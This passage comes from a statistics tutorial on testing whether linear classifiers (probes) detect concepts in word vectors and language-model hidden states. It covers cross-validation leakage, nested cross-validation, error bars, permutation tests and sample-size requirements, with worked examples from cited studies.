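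Repeating the five-fold procedure with new shuffles and averaging the results reduces the variation caused by the random split. *Estimating misclassification error* describes 10 to 30 repeats as generally accepted practice. Every repeat uses the same 300 words, so repeating can't reduce the variation that comes from which words are on the list.

Leave-one-out cross-validation holds out one word at a time. Because it trains on almost the whole list, it avoids most of the slight underestimate of performance that comes from training on 240 words instead of 300. But its estimates tend to vary more than those from larger folds, and on balanced lists it can produce scores far below chance. Five or ten stratified folds are a better default.

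### Related words belong in the same fold

Suppose "angry" is among the training words and "angrily" is in the held-out fold. Their vectors are probably close together, so the classifier can label "angrily" correctly just because it fitted "angry", even if the matrix has no direction for anger in general. All forms of a word must therefore stay in one fold, including inflections, spelling variants and capitalised versions. To ensure this, one can group the words into families, then shuffle the families and divide them among the folds.

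Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, gives the equivalent rule for brain imaging. If a study has several scanning sessions per person, each person's sessions must all be in the training set or all in the test set. Otherwise, the classifier may succeed by identifying the person.

In the extreme case, the same word appears in both the training and test sets. Rosa, Musil and Mareček (2020), in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, trained linear classifiers to predict parts of speech from the word embeddings of a Czech–English translation model. With 50 training sentences, accuracy was 98.5% on words from those sentences and 74.3% on comparable words outside the training data. With 30,000 sentences, the gap was still more than five points. In a test on word lists, removing duplicates prevents this, but near-duplicates must also be grouped in the same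 fold.

Splitting matched pairs across folds can have the opposite effect and lower the score. If the concept is "female" and the comparison list contains a male partner for each word, the nearest training word to a held-out "aunt" may well be "uncle", which has the wrong label. Such pairs should therefore stay together too.

### The best of twenty settings

Five-fold cross-validation is enough for the test if λ is fixed in advance, but not if someone tries several values and reports the best score.

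With coin-toss labels, accuracy on 60 words has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of √(0.25/60), or about 6.5 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 20 settings is therefore expected to score

50% + 1.87 × 6.5% ≈ 62%

without any of them being better than chance. If each setting's score comes from 300 independent predictions, the standard deviation is 2.9 points and the best of 20 is expected to reach about 55%.

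These figures overstate the inflation for a real grid, because neighbouring values of λ produce classifiers that agree on most words, so their scores are correlated. Trying 20 values of λ may give no more chances of a lucky score than trying three or four independent settings. Choices that change the classifier more, such as which dimensions to keep or which of several models to test, produce scores that are closer to independent.

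Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias in simulations. They generated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 features to imitate studies of gene activity. The two classes did not differ, so the true accuracy was 50%. For each dataset, they tuned a classifier by cross-validation and recorded the best setting's accuracy. Shrunken centroids, a variant of the nearest-mean classifier, averaged 62.2% and exceeded 70% on 18.5% of the datasets. A support vector machine averaged 58.3%.

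Trying several analyses by hand and keeping the best one can also inflate the score. Varoquaux took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places, and swapped the labels in every other session so that the expected accuracy was 50%. He ran almost 50 standard analyses that differed in the classifier, the smoothing and the number of brain locations. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With six sessions the highest was 57%, and with four it was 71%. Part of this difference came from which sessions were used, since the average score also changed between subsets. But a researcher who had tried a few of these analyses on four sessions and kept the best one could easily have reported a false discovery.

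### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation treats the choice of λ as part of training, and repeats that choice without the test words each time. In the running example it works like this:

1. Make the five outer folds of 60 words and hold out the first.
2. Split the remaining 240 words into five inner folds of 48, again stratified.
3. For each λ in the grid, run ordinary cross-validation on the inner folds, training on 192 words and testing on 48.
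4. Pick the λ with the best inner score and refit the classifier on all 240 words.
5. Classify the 60 outer words, once.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other outer folds, then pool the 300 outer predictions.

A grid of seven values needs 35 inner fits and one refit per outer fold, or 180 fits in total. The outer folds may select different values of λ, which is acceptable because the pooled score measures the whole procedure, including the choice of λ. The final w comes from running steps 2 to 4 on all 300 words.

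The inner scores are still inflated because λ was chosen to maximise them, but only the outer scores are reported. The 60 outer words aren't used to choose λ, so with coin-toss labels their expected score is 50% however many settings the inner loop tries. In a second simulation, Varma and Simon made ten of the 6,000 features differ between the classes. The tuned support vector machine had a true accuracy of 68.0%, and the nested estimate averaged 64.7%.

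According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone had already described the same procedure as "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice", and Varma and Simon showed how large the bias can be in practice.

Nested cross-validation only prevents bias from choices made inside the loop. If a researcher gets a nested score of 54%, then switches to another scaling method and gets 59%, the second score has the same kind of bias, because the researcher used the outer scores to choose the method. The researcher can avoid this by including the scaling method in the inner grid or by choosing it in advance on a different concept.

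### Selecting dimensions before splitting

Suppose someone uses all 300 words to find the 50 dimensions in which the concept words and comparison words differ most, then runs a correct five-fold cross-validation on those dimensions. No classifier trains on its test words, but the labels of those words have already influenced the choice of dimensions.

Selecting dimensions using the full word list has a much larger effect than choosing λ. With random 4,096-dimensional Gaussian vectors, meaningless labels and 150 words per list, the difference between the two means in any one dimension has a standard deviation of √(2/150), or about 0.115, times the standard deviation of the words in that dimension. The 50 largest differences average about 2.8 times that, or a third of the words' standard deviation. These chance differences were found in all 300 words, so on average the held-out words share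 them. A difference-of-means classifier trained on the other 240 words will therefore score a typical held-out word about one standard deviation on the correct side of the boundary, for an expected accuracy of about 84%. Selecting 500 dimensions instead of 50 raises this to about 97%. Using all 4,096 brings it back to 50%, because no selection has taken place.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, identified this leak in cancer studies that had picked informative genes from thousands of candidates using few tissue samples. Varma and Simon, citing this and related work, report that selecting genes outside the cross-validation loop produces error estimates close to zero even when the classes don't differ. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* calls the bias well known but says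 that a fairly large number of publications still contained it.

Repeating the selection inside every training part restores the expected 50% for meaningless labels. Any other step that uses the labels needs the same treatment. Deleting concept words because the classifier keeps getting them wrong is a leak of this kind, even though it may feel like cleaning up the list.

Steps that ignore the labels are much less dangerous. If someone centres the vectors using the mean of all 300 words, the test vectors slightly influence the classifier, but their labels don't. With randomly assigned labels, the expected accuracy therefore stays at 50%, so centring can't create the appearance of a concept. The same is true of scaling and of principal components computed without labels. Using only the training words is still better, since it takes no extra work and keeps the held-out words entirely out of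 the fit. A mean computed over the whole vocabulary is also fine.

Centring each list by its own mean, however, uses the labels. The 150 vectors in each list then add up to zero, so the mean of the 120 training words in a class is minus one quarter of the mean of the 30 held-out words. A difference-of-means classifier therefore points in the opposite direction to the difference between the held-out means, and with random Gaussian vectors it misclassifies almost every held-out word.

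### How a score can fall below chance

A score of 46% on 300 words is usually noise. A score of 20%, or scores that stay below 50% over many concepts, indicate a dependence between the training and test labels.

In leave-one-out cross-validation on balanced lists, the class of the held-out word determines which class is more common in the training set. With 150 concept words and 150 comparison words, a classifier that ignores the vectors and always predicts the more common training class should score 50%. But when a concept word is held out, 149 concept words and 150 comparison words remain, so the classifier wrongly predicts "comparison". Holding out a comparison word causes the opposite error, so the classifier gets all 300 words wrong. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* describes the same failure with 50 examples per class and recommends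 stratified folds for this reason.

A heavily penalised logistic regression behaves almost like this majority classifier, because its scores all lie close to log(n₊/n₋). This value is log(149/150), or about −0.007, when a concept word is held out, and about +0.007 when a comparison word is held out. Even this small offset determines every prediction if w is small enough, and both accuracy and pooled AUC then drop to zero.

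*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2025) measures the effect on random features and labels, where a fair evaluation should give an average AUC of 0.5. Under leave-one-out, L2-penalised logistic regression averaged 0.23. Its AUC was 0 with the strongest penalties and 0.48 with the weakest. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour classifier averaged 0.48, since their predictions depend less on the class proportions.

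This also distorts the choice of λ, because leave-one-out lowers the scores of strong penalties for a reason unrelated to how well they generalise. On a medical dataset about complications of immunotherapy, Austin and colleagues found that the best penalty under leave-one-out was at least 10,000 times weaker than the best one under a corrected version. Nesting doesn't help if the outer loop is leave-one-out. On data without any class difference, Varma and Simon's nested accuracy estimate for shrunken centroids averaged 45.8%. The shift in class proportions may explain this, since their outer loop left out one sample at a time from two classes of 20. They attributed the shortfall to training on 39 samples instead of 40, which is less likely because the expected accuracy is 50% for any number of samples when there is no difference to learn.

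The correction by Austin and colleagues keeps the class proportions constant by removing one randomly chosen training example of the opposite class whenever an example is held out. Exactly stratified folds also keep the proportions constant. In the running example, every training part has 120 words of each kind, so the problem doesn't arise. With lists of 152 and 149 words, dropping two words from the first and four from the second makes exact stratification possible. Keeping word families together can also unbalance the folds slightly, but giving the two classes equal total weight in the loss removes most of the effect.

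### Why the spread between folds is not an error bar

Many papers report a cross-validated accuracy with an error bar equal to the standard deviation of the k fold scores divided by √k. This formula assumes that the scores are independent, which fold scores are not. In five-fold cross-validation with 300 words, any two of the 240-word training sets share 180 words, and every word that tests one classifier helps to train the other four.

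Suppose each fold score has variance s² and each pair of fold scores has covariance c. The variance of their mean is then

s²/k + c(k − 1)/k

The differences between fold scores can only be used to estimate s² − c, because a shift that affects all the folds equally doesn't change them. The usual formula therefore gives (s² − c)/k on average, which is too small by exactly c. For example, if the word list is unusually easy, all five scores rise together and the error bar stays the same.

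Even a very small correlation between predictions can make the accuracy estimate much less precise. At 75% accuracy, 300 independent predictions give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If every pair of predictions has a correlation of 0.01, the standard error doubles to 5.0 points. This correlation can't be determined from the results. Bates and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no unbiased estimator of the variance of the accuracy estimate exists for a single run of cross-validation.

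In a simulation with 90 samples and 1,000 features, Bates and colleagues computed 90% confidence intervals as if the individual errors were independent. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times wider to miss it only 10% of the time.

Varoquaux compared error bars based on the fold scores with the actual errors. He drew samples from two Gaussian classes, adjusted so that a linear support vector machine would get about 75% right. He then compared each cross-validated accuracy with the same classifier's accuracy on 10,000 new samples, repeating this 1,000 times for each sample size. The table shows the range of differences between the two accuracies, in percentage points, leaving out the most extreme 5% on each side.

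| Samples | Leave-one-out: fold-based bar | Leave-one-out: actual | 50 random splits: fold-based bar | 50 random splits: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

Repeated splits gave more accurate estimates but far more misleading error bars. Each extra split increases the divisor √k, so the error bar can shrink towards zero while the actual error hardly changes. Treating twenty repeats of five-fold cross-validation as 100 independent scores has the same flaw.

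Most of the actual error comes from the limited number of test samples, not from unstable training. When Varoquaux replaced the trained classifier with the best possible one, which used no training data, the errors were about as large. They would therefore remain even with a better classifier, though a longer word list can reduce them.

As a rule of thumb, he suggests ±15 points for 30 samples, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000. If a concept classifier has a cross-validated accuracy of 75% on the 300 words of the running example, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 81%. The range should be wider if the list contains many related forms, because 300 words from 200 families carry less information than 300 unrelated words.

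Bates and colleagues offer a more exact method. They also call it nested cross-validation, but it estimates the uncertainty of the score and doesn't choose settings. It repeatedly holds out a fold, cross-validates on the remaining data, and compares that estimate with the score on the held-out fold. In the simulation with 90 samples, it reduced the misses to about 13%. It needs around 1,000 times as many fits as ordinary cross-validation, which is practical for a linear classifier on a few hundred words.

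## Shuffling the labels: the permutation test

Suppose nested cross-validation gives the running example a held-out accuracy of 70%, or 210 of the 300 words right. Meaningless labels would give 50% on average, but single results vary, and we can't tell by how much from the spread between folds. A permutation test measures this variation by shuffling the labels among the words, which breaks any connection with the vectors, and then repeating the whole analysis. The scores from a few hundred shuffles form a null distribution, which we can compare with the score from the real labels.

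Golland and Fischl demonstrated the permutation test on classifiers of medical scans, which, like classifiers of word vectors, are trained on few examples with many dimensions each.

### The null hypothesis and the algorithm

The null hypothesis is that the labels are exchangeable given the vectors. *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* calls observations exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. In the running example, this means that, given the 300 vectors, each of the roughly 9 × 10^88 ways to assign each label to 150 words was equally likely to be the actual labeling. The hypothesis makes no assumption about the vectors, which can be clustered, correlated or far from Gaussian.

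The test has five steps:

1. Run the full procedure on the true labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the 300 labels among the words and leave the vectors alone. There are still 150 of each label.
3. Run the full procedure again, from making the stratified folds to choosing λ, and record the new score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled scores.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the true one. If there are b of them, the p-value is

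p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

A tie counts against the concept. Ties are common, because accuracy on 300 words can take only 301 values.

### Why the formula adds one

If the null hypothesis is true, the true labelling is equivalent to a random one, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores. With 99 shuffles, the true score has a 5% chance of being in the top five of 100, which is exactly when p is 0.05 or less. The formula adds one to both the count of high scores and the total because each includes the true labelling.

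Many researchers have used b/B instead. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why this is a mistake even though b/B is an unbiased estimate of the probability that a shuffled score reaches the true one. An estimate sometimes falls below 0.05 when the real probability is above it, and this happens often enough to raise the rate of false positives. If someone rejects the null hypothesis whenever b/B is at most α, the false-positive rate is

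(⌊Bα⌋ + 1) / (B + 1)

where ⌊Bα⌋ is Bα rounded down. For α = 0.05, that is 9.5% with 20 shuffles and 5.1% with 1,000.

The error is small in absolute terms for large B, but b/B can also be exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would get p = 0 even if no gene differed between the groups, and no correction for multiple testing would raise those p-values above zero.

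*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if no shuffle repeats another or reproduces the true labelling, and slightly conservative if shuffles can repeat. The difference doesn't matter here because there are 9 × 10^88 possible labellings.

The number of shuffles sets the smallest p-value that the test can give.

| Shuffles, B | Smallest p | Shuffled scores that may reach the true one at p ≤ 0.05 |
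|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 | 0 |
| 99 | 1/100 = 0.01 | 4 |
| 999 | 1/1,000 = 0.001 | 49 |

As Phipson and Smyth point out, a small B reduces the test's power but doesn't make it invalid. Suppose 1% of all possible shuffled scores reach the true score. With 20 shuffles, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them reaches it, which pushes p above 0.05. With 99 shuffles, the chance that p exceeds 0.05 is about 0.3%. The p-value is also noisier when B is small. If the exact value is 0.05, the standard deviation of the computed one is about 0.02 for 99 shuffles and 0.007 for 999. Twenty shuffles are enough for a quick check, but 999 are better for a reported result, and someone who tests many concepts at once may need more.

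### The running example at 70%

If the 300 answers under shuffled labels were independent, their accuracy would have a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, and 70% would be almost seven standard deviations above chance.

The predictions for different words aren't independent, because two words in different folds help to train each other's classifiers. If their vectors are similar, each makes the other more likely to be classified correctly when a shuffle gives them the same label, and less likely when it gives them different labels. For random Gaussian vectors and a difference-of-means classifier, this raises the standard deviation of the shuffled scores to about 3.7 points. A score of 70% is still more than five standard deviations above chance, so none of 999 shuffled scores should come near it, which would give p = 1/1,000.

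The dependence between answers matters more for a weaker result. With 166 of 300 words right (55.3%), a binomial test, which treats the answers as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.04. The permutation test would give about 0.08 under the same Gaussian assumptions. Real word vectors will produce a different spread of scores, so it is better to measure the spread by shuffling than to take it from a formula.

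### Whatever used the labels has to be repeated

A shuffled score is only comparable with the true score if both come from the same procedure. The most common mistake is to choose λ once, on the true labels, and reuse it for every shuffle. Suppose someone tries 20 settings, reports the best cross-validated score, and scores the shuffled labels with only the best setting. This compares the highest of 20 true-label scores with shuffled scores from a single setting. If the settings were independent, the test would reject a true null hypothesis 64% of the time at the 5% level. Neighbouring values of λ give similar classifiers, so the false positive rate for a real grid is lower, but still above 5%.

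Nested cross-validation removes this bias from the true score, but each shuffle should still repeat the inner search for λ, because keeping λ fixed can change the width of the null distribution. If λ was fixed before anyone looked at the labels, there is no search to repeat.

Repeating the whole analysis for each shuffle gives some protection even when the analysis is flawed. For example, using all 300 words to select the 50 dimensions that differ most between the two groups, before the split, produces an accuracy of about 84% even when the labels are meaningless. If each shuffle repeats the selection, the shuffled scores also average about 84%, so the p-value is valid even though the accuracy is inflated. If each shuffle reuses the dimensions selected with the original labels, the shuffled scores centre on about 50%, and the leak makes the 84% look statistically significant.

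Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, did not repeat one such choice for each shuffle. Zhao scored 636 sentences from −5 to 5 for the state of mind they express and trained ridge regressions to predict the score from five kinds of vectors. One kind came from layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Zhao had picked in a preliminary sweep partly because the scores were easy to decode there. For each of 200 shuffles, Zhao kept that layer and reran the regression on the same 20 train–test splits. Keeping the layer fixed could easily determine whether a borderline result passes the test, but it hardly matters here, since the regression explained 78% of the variance in held-out scores while the shuffled results stayed near chance.

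Estimated corrections cause the same problem. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tested whether benchmark questions had been in a model's training data by training linear classifiers to distinguish them from questions withheld from training. He subtracted a baseline estimated from a random split of the withheld questions and kept it fixed in all the shuffles. One result reached p = 0.0075. When he re-estimated the baseline with eight different splits, it varied more than the shuffled scores did. Adding that variation to the null distribution raised the p-value to 0.0745, and he withdrew the verdict.

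The folds should also stay balanced after each shuffle. If the labels are shuffled freely across the original folds, a fold may end up with 35 concept words and 25 comparison words, leaving 115 and 125 for training. As in leave-one-out, this imbalance can push the scores of a heavily penalised classifier below 50%. Only the shuffled scores are affected, so p comes out too small. To avoid this, one can either make new stratified folds after every shuffle or shuffle the labels separately within each fold.

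### Training labels alone, and a single shuffle

In cross-validation, the labels must be shuffled before the data are split, so that each word has the same shuffled label in training and in testing. Shuffling only the training labels and scoring the predictions against the true labels removes the mutual influence between words in different folds from the null distribution but not from the true score. In the Gaussian example, this lowers the standard deviation of the shuffled scores from 3.7 to 2.9 points, and a test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis about 10% of the time.

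With a separate test set, shuffling only the training labels is legitimate, since no example is ever in both roles.

Some studies shuffle the labels once, get a score near 50%, and present this as the chance level. A single shuffle can expose a gross leak in the code, because a score of 80% on meaningless labels means something is wrong. But it doesn't show how much chance scores vary, and with B = 1 the smallest possible p-value is 0.5.

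### A search repeated a thousand times

Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, give a good example of how to include the search. They studied whether a language model's hidden states encode how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question. For example, reminder letters with energy-saving tips may reduce electricity use even in homes that can't install a smart meter. Such a finding counts against one assumption about the meters' effect but is irrelevant to another. A ridge classifier assigned each prompt one of four labels: the evidence favours the claim, challenges it, leaves it unresolved, or concerns a different question.

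They trained the classifier on 144 prompts and tested it on 49 pairs of other prompts. The two prompts in a pair contained the same evidence but asked different causal questions. A pair counted as recovered only if the classifier got both prompts right.

In their most demanding test, they left out one of nine types of evidence at a time. They chose the penalty from five values by cross-validation on the remaining types, refitted, and classified the test prompts of the omitted type. They repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty, for each of 1,000 shuffles of the training labels. With the true labels, the classifiers recovered 20 of the 49 pairs in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and reached a balanced accuracy of 66.6% over three classes. No shuffled run did as well on either measure, so p = 1/1,001 for both.

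Kong and Li's main tests, on three models, also gave p-values of 0.001. These tests used a penalty fixed in advance, so each shuffle only required refitting the classifier. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the number of recovered pairs in Qwen3-8B from 21 to 29, but they didn't run a permutation test that repeated the penalty search for each shuffle. The 29 therefore has weaker statistical support than the 21.

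### Shuffling features within a class

Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, distinguish label shuffling from another permutation test with a different null hypothesis. Shuffling labels over all examples tests whether the vectors and the labels are related at all. The other test keeps the labels and shuffles each feature's values separately within each class. In the running example, it would shuffle the values of the first of the 4,096 coordinates among the 150 concept words, then separately among the 150 comparison words, and do the same for every other coordinate with a new shuffle.

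This preserves the distribution of each coordinate within each class, and therefore the class means, but destroys the dependence between coordinates within a class. The null hypothesis is that the coordinates are independent given the class. A small p-value means that the classifier does better on the real vectors than on the scrambled ones, and so uses how the coordinates vary together.

A case with two coordinates shows the difference. Let both contain the same random number u, with a standard deviation of 3, and let the label shift them slightly in opposite directions:

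x₁ = u + y/2, x₂ = u − y/2

Subtracting one coordinate from the other cancels u and leaves the label, so a linear classifier gets every word right. Within-class shuffling gives the two coordinates of each word unrelated values of u, which no longer cancel, and the best linear classifier gets only about 59% of the words right. Both permutation tests would reject their null hypotheses here.

If each coordinate instead carried some information about the label and the coordinates were otherwise independent, label shuffling would still reject its null hypothesis but feature shuffling would not, even though the matrix would encode the concept. Label shuffling is therefore the relevant test of whether the matrix encodes a concept. Feature shuffling also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating all the vectors changes which numbers get shuffled together, but it doesn't change the predictions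 of a ridge classifier on unscaled coordinates.

### When only some shuffles are allowed

Free shuffling assumes that any word could have had any label, which is often false for word lists. For example, "angry", "angrily" and "anger" are either all concept words or all comparison words, but a free shuffle usually splits them up.

Suppose the 300 words consist of 100 families of three, and the members of a family have almost identical vectors. The classifier then gets a whole family right or wrong, so the score on the true labels varies like a score on 100 words. Freely shuffled labels differ within a family, so the shuffled scores vary like scores on 300 words. The null distribution is therefore too narrow by a factor of √3, and a test at the 5% level will have a false positive rate of about 17%. Keeping each family in one fold doesn't solve this, because the labels are still shuffled within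 families.

The remedy is to shuffle whole families. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls this whole-block exchangeability, in which the blocks change places but the observations inside each block stay together. If each list must keep 150 words, only families of the same size can swap labels.

Other designs require shuffling within blocks. If each word on the female list is paired with a counterpart on the comparison list, such as "aunt" with "uncle", each pair contains exactly one concept word. A free shuffle would often give both words in a pair the same label, which the design rules out. A permitted shuffle instead swaps the labels within some of the pairs, which still allows 2^150 labellings for 150 pairs. Labels can likewise be shuffled within bins of words with similar frequency.

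Kong and Li used 18 study scenarios with eight prompts each. In each shuffle, they drew a random one-to-one remapping of the four labels for each scenario and applied it to all eight of its prompts. Prompts in the same scenario that shared a label still shared one after the shuffle, but a label no longer meant the same thing across scenarios. With 24 possible remappings per scenario, there are about 7 × 10^24 combinations.

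According to *Multi-level block permutation*, block restrictions control false positives even under strong dependence, but some loss of power is unavoidable. The loss can be severe when there are few blocks. If each list consists of five themes and only whole themes can swap labels, there are 252 possible labellings, so p can't go below 1/252, about 0.004, however many shuffles one draws. With so few labellings, random shuffles also repeat each other and sometimes reproduce the true labelling, which makes the usual formula somewhat conservative. For two groups of five and 100 shuffles, none of which reaches the true score, Phipson and Smyth calculate an exact p-value of 0.0080, while the formula gives 0.0099.

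### A shortcut for ridge classifiers

One run of the nested procedure takes 180 fits, so running it on the true labels and 999 shuffles takes 180,000. A ridge classifier with a fixed λ avoids nearly all of this work.

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the 240 training vectors, centred on their mean, and let y be the list of their labels, +1 or −1. With equally many labels of each kind, the intercept is zero, and the ridge solution is

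w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. The score of a held-out word with vector x, centred in the same way, is therefore

xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + a₂₄₀y₂₄₀

This is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights a₁ to a₂₄₀ depend on the vectors, the folds and λ, but not on the labels.

Now write the weights for each of the 300 words into one row of a 300 × 300 matrix Π, with zeros in the columns of the words that share its fold. All the out-of-fold scores come from a single multiplication:

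scores = Πy

A shuffle changes only y, so multiplying Π by the shuffled labels gives exactly the scores that five newly fitted classifiers would give. This takes about n² multiplications per shuffle, or at most 90,000 in the running example. Computing Π also takes little computation, because an equivalent form of the solution, Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, only requires inverting a 240 × 240 matrix for each fold. Since Π is computed for one set of folds, the labels should be shuffled within folds to keep the training parts balanced.

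Braun used this shortcut with two sets of 1,000 items each and vectors of 2,048 dimensions. Building the matrix took 6.5 seconds, and 2,000 shuffles then took 2.4 seconds. He estimated that refitting the classifier for each shuffle would have taken 1.9 hours.

He also compared it with a method that seems to need less computation, which resamples the test items but keeps the fitted classifier. On simulated data with no effect, that method rejected the null hypothesis in 3.0% to 8.7% of cases at a nominal level of 5%, because it does not account for how much the classifier would change if it were fitted to other labels. The permutation test rejected it in 2.0% to 2.5% of cases.

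The shortcut uses the same Π for every shuffle, but if the labels are used to choose λ, Π depends on them too and can change between shuffles. Braun chose λ on an inner split of the training data, so his matrix was independent of the labels only after λ was fixed. One can also repeat the search for each shuffle by computing the matrices for every λ in the grid in advance. With seven values of λ, and with the four remaining outer folds serving as the inner folds, each shuffle then takes about 1.6 million multiplications. A thousand shuffles would still finish within seconds on a laptop.

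The shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression, because its solution weights each training vector using the fitted probability of the wrong label, which depends on all the labels. No fixed matrix turns labels into scores, so every shuffle needs a new fit.

Braun expects ridge and logistic classifiers to rank a model's layers similarly, but he says this still needs checking. Anyone who wants the faster test can use a ridge classifier for both the true score and the null distribution, since comparing a logistic regression's true score with a ridge classifier's null distribution would mix two procedures.

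### What rejection means

A small p-value is evidence that the labels and the vectors depend on each other, but it doesn't show why. If the concept words are common and the comparison words come from random pages of a dictionary, the classifier may be separating frequent words from rare ones. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection with word frequency, spelling and part of speech along with their connection with the concept, so the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

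The p-value doesn't measure the strength of the dependence either. In Zhao's study, the share of variance explained ranged from 63% to 79% across the five kinds of vectors, but all five had the same p-value, 1/201, because no shuffle explained nearly as much variance. With enough words, an accuracy of 52% would also reach the smallest possible p-value.

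## How many words are needed, and how far above chance is enough

A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect, because it also depends on the number of words. With a few dozen words, even an accuracy of 60% can fail to reach significance. A short list can also lower the accuracy itself, because a classifier trained on few words estimates the concept direction poorly. The test can therefore miss a concept that the matrix encodes well.

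### The lowest score that counts as above chance

If the labels were meaningless and the held-out answers independent, the number of correct answers would follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n coin tosses. The normal approximation puts the one-sided 5% threshold for accuracy at

50% + 1.645 × 50% / √n

This gives 60.6% for 60 held-out words and 54.7% for 300. Because the number of correct words must be whole, the exact test requires 37 correct out of 60 (61.7%) or 165 out of 300 (55.0%).

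A classifier whose true accuracy is right at the threshold passes about half the time. To pass four times in five, its true accuracy must be 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold, which is about 66% for 60 words and 57% for 300. The table gives the number of held-out words needed to detect a given true accuracy four times in five.

| True accuracy | Independent answers | Cross-validated answers |
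|---|---|---|
| 52% | 3,900 | 6,300 |
| 55% | 620 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 150 | 250 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 |
| 70% | 37 | 60 |

Researchers who decode brain signals face the same problem. In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) warned them that classifiers often score well above 50% on pure noise when there are few trials.

The binomial figures are too optimistic for cross-validation because the folds are not independent. For a difference-of-means classifier on random Gaussian vectors, this dependence multiplies the variance of the shuffled scores by 1 + 2/π, or about 1.64, whatever the number of words. The last column of the table includes this factor. In the running example, it raises the threshold from 55% to 56% and the accuracy that the test detects four times in five from 57% to 59%.

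*Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies* (Noirhomme et al., 2014) found that cross-validated scores on random data do not follow the binomial distribution. In a brain–computer interface experiment with 16 patients who had disorders of consciousness, accuracy was above chance for three patients according to the binomial test, but for only one according to the permutation test.

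Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, measured the effect for AUC. They study probes that look for gender, race, religion or age in the hidden states of language models. For independent answers and meaningless labels, AUC has a standard deviation of

√((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊n₋))

or 3.3 percentage points for 150 words of each kind. When they ran their whole cross-validation procedure on pure noise, the actual standard deviation was 1.17 to 1.31 times larger, and a test at the 5% level gave false positives in 6.7% to 11.0% of runs. Treating five repeats of the cross-validation as independent raised this to between 22% and 32%. They therefore multiplied the standard deviation by 1.4 in all their tests, which brought the false positive rate below 5%. A permutation test needs no such factor.

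### The same AUC with 59 and with 300 examples

In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) tested whether diagnoses can be predicted from the vectors that pretrained models produce from EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. One probe had to distinguish 36 people with Alzheimer's disease from 23 with frontotemporal dementia, using one vector of 38,912 dimensions per person. It reached an AUC of 0.670, but nine of 100 shuffles scored at least as high, which gives p = 0.099. The shuffled AUCs had a mean of 0.517 and a standard deviation of 0.106, so the unshuffled score was only 1.4 standard deviations above their mean.

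The lowest AUC that Hai and Li report for their mixed texts is almost identical, at 0.671, but they had 300 texts. The largest p-value in those tests was 0.00013.

In another of Zare's tests, a probe distinguished seizures from other brain activity with an AUC of 0.793. With 9,712 four-second segments, the AUCs from shuffled labels had a standard deviation of only 0.010, and none came close to 0.793. This clearly shows that the vectors are related to the labels, but the probe's performance varied between patients, with a standard deviation in AUC of 0.18 across the 23 of them.

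A probe must score much further above chance to show that it can detect something in practice than to show that the vectors and labels are related. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. On Llama-3-8B, the AUC was 0.80 for new questions from the same exam and 0.60 for questions from a different one. The second figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.63, so luck is unlikely to explain it. But a probe that ranks a correct answer above a wrong one only 60% of the time is of little use for catching medical errors, and the researchers treat this result as a failure to transfer.

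### Why a real concept can score low

Suppose the concept words have mean μ, the comparison words have mean −μ, and within each class every coordinate varies independently with variance 1. Let m be the length of μ. A classifier that knew μ would, at best, correctly classify a fraction Φ(m) of new words, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For m = 1.5, this is 93%.

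In practice, the classifier has to estimate μ. The mean-difference classifier reverses the sign of the comparison words and averages all n training vectors:

w = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ = μ + ε

The error ε has a variance of 1/n in each of the d dimensions, so its squared length is about d/n.

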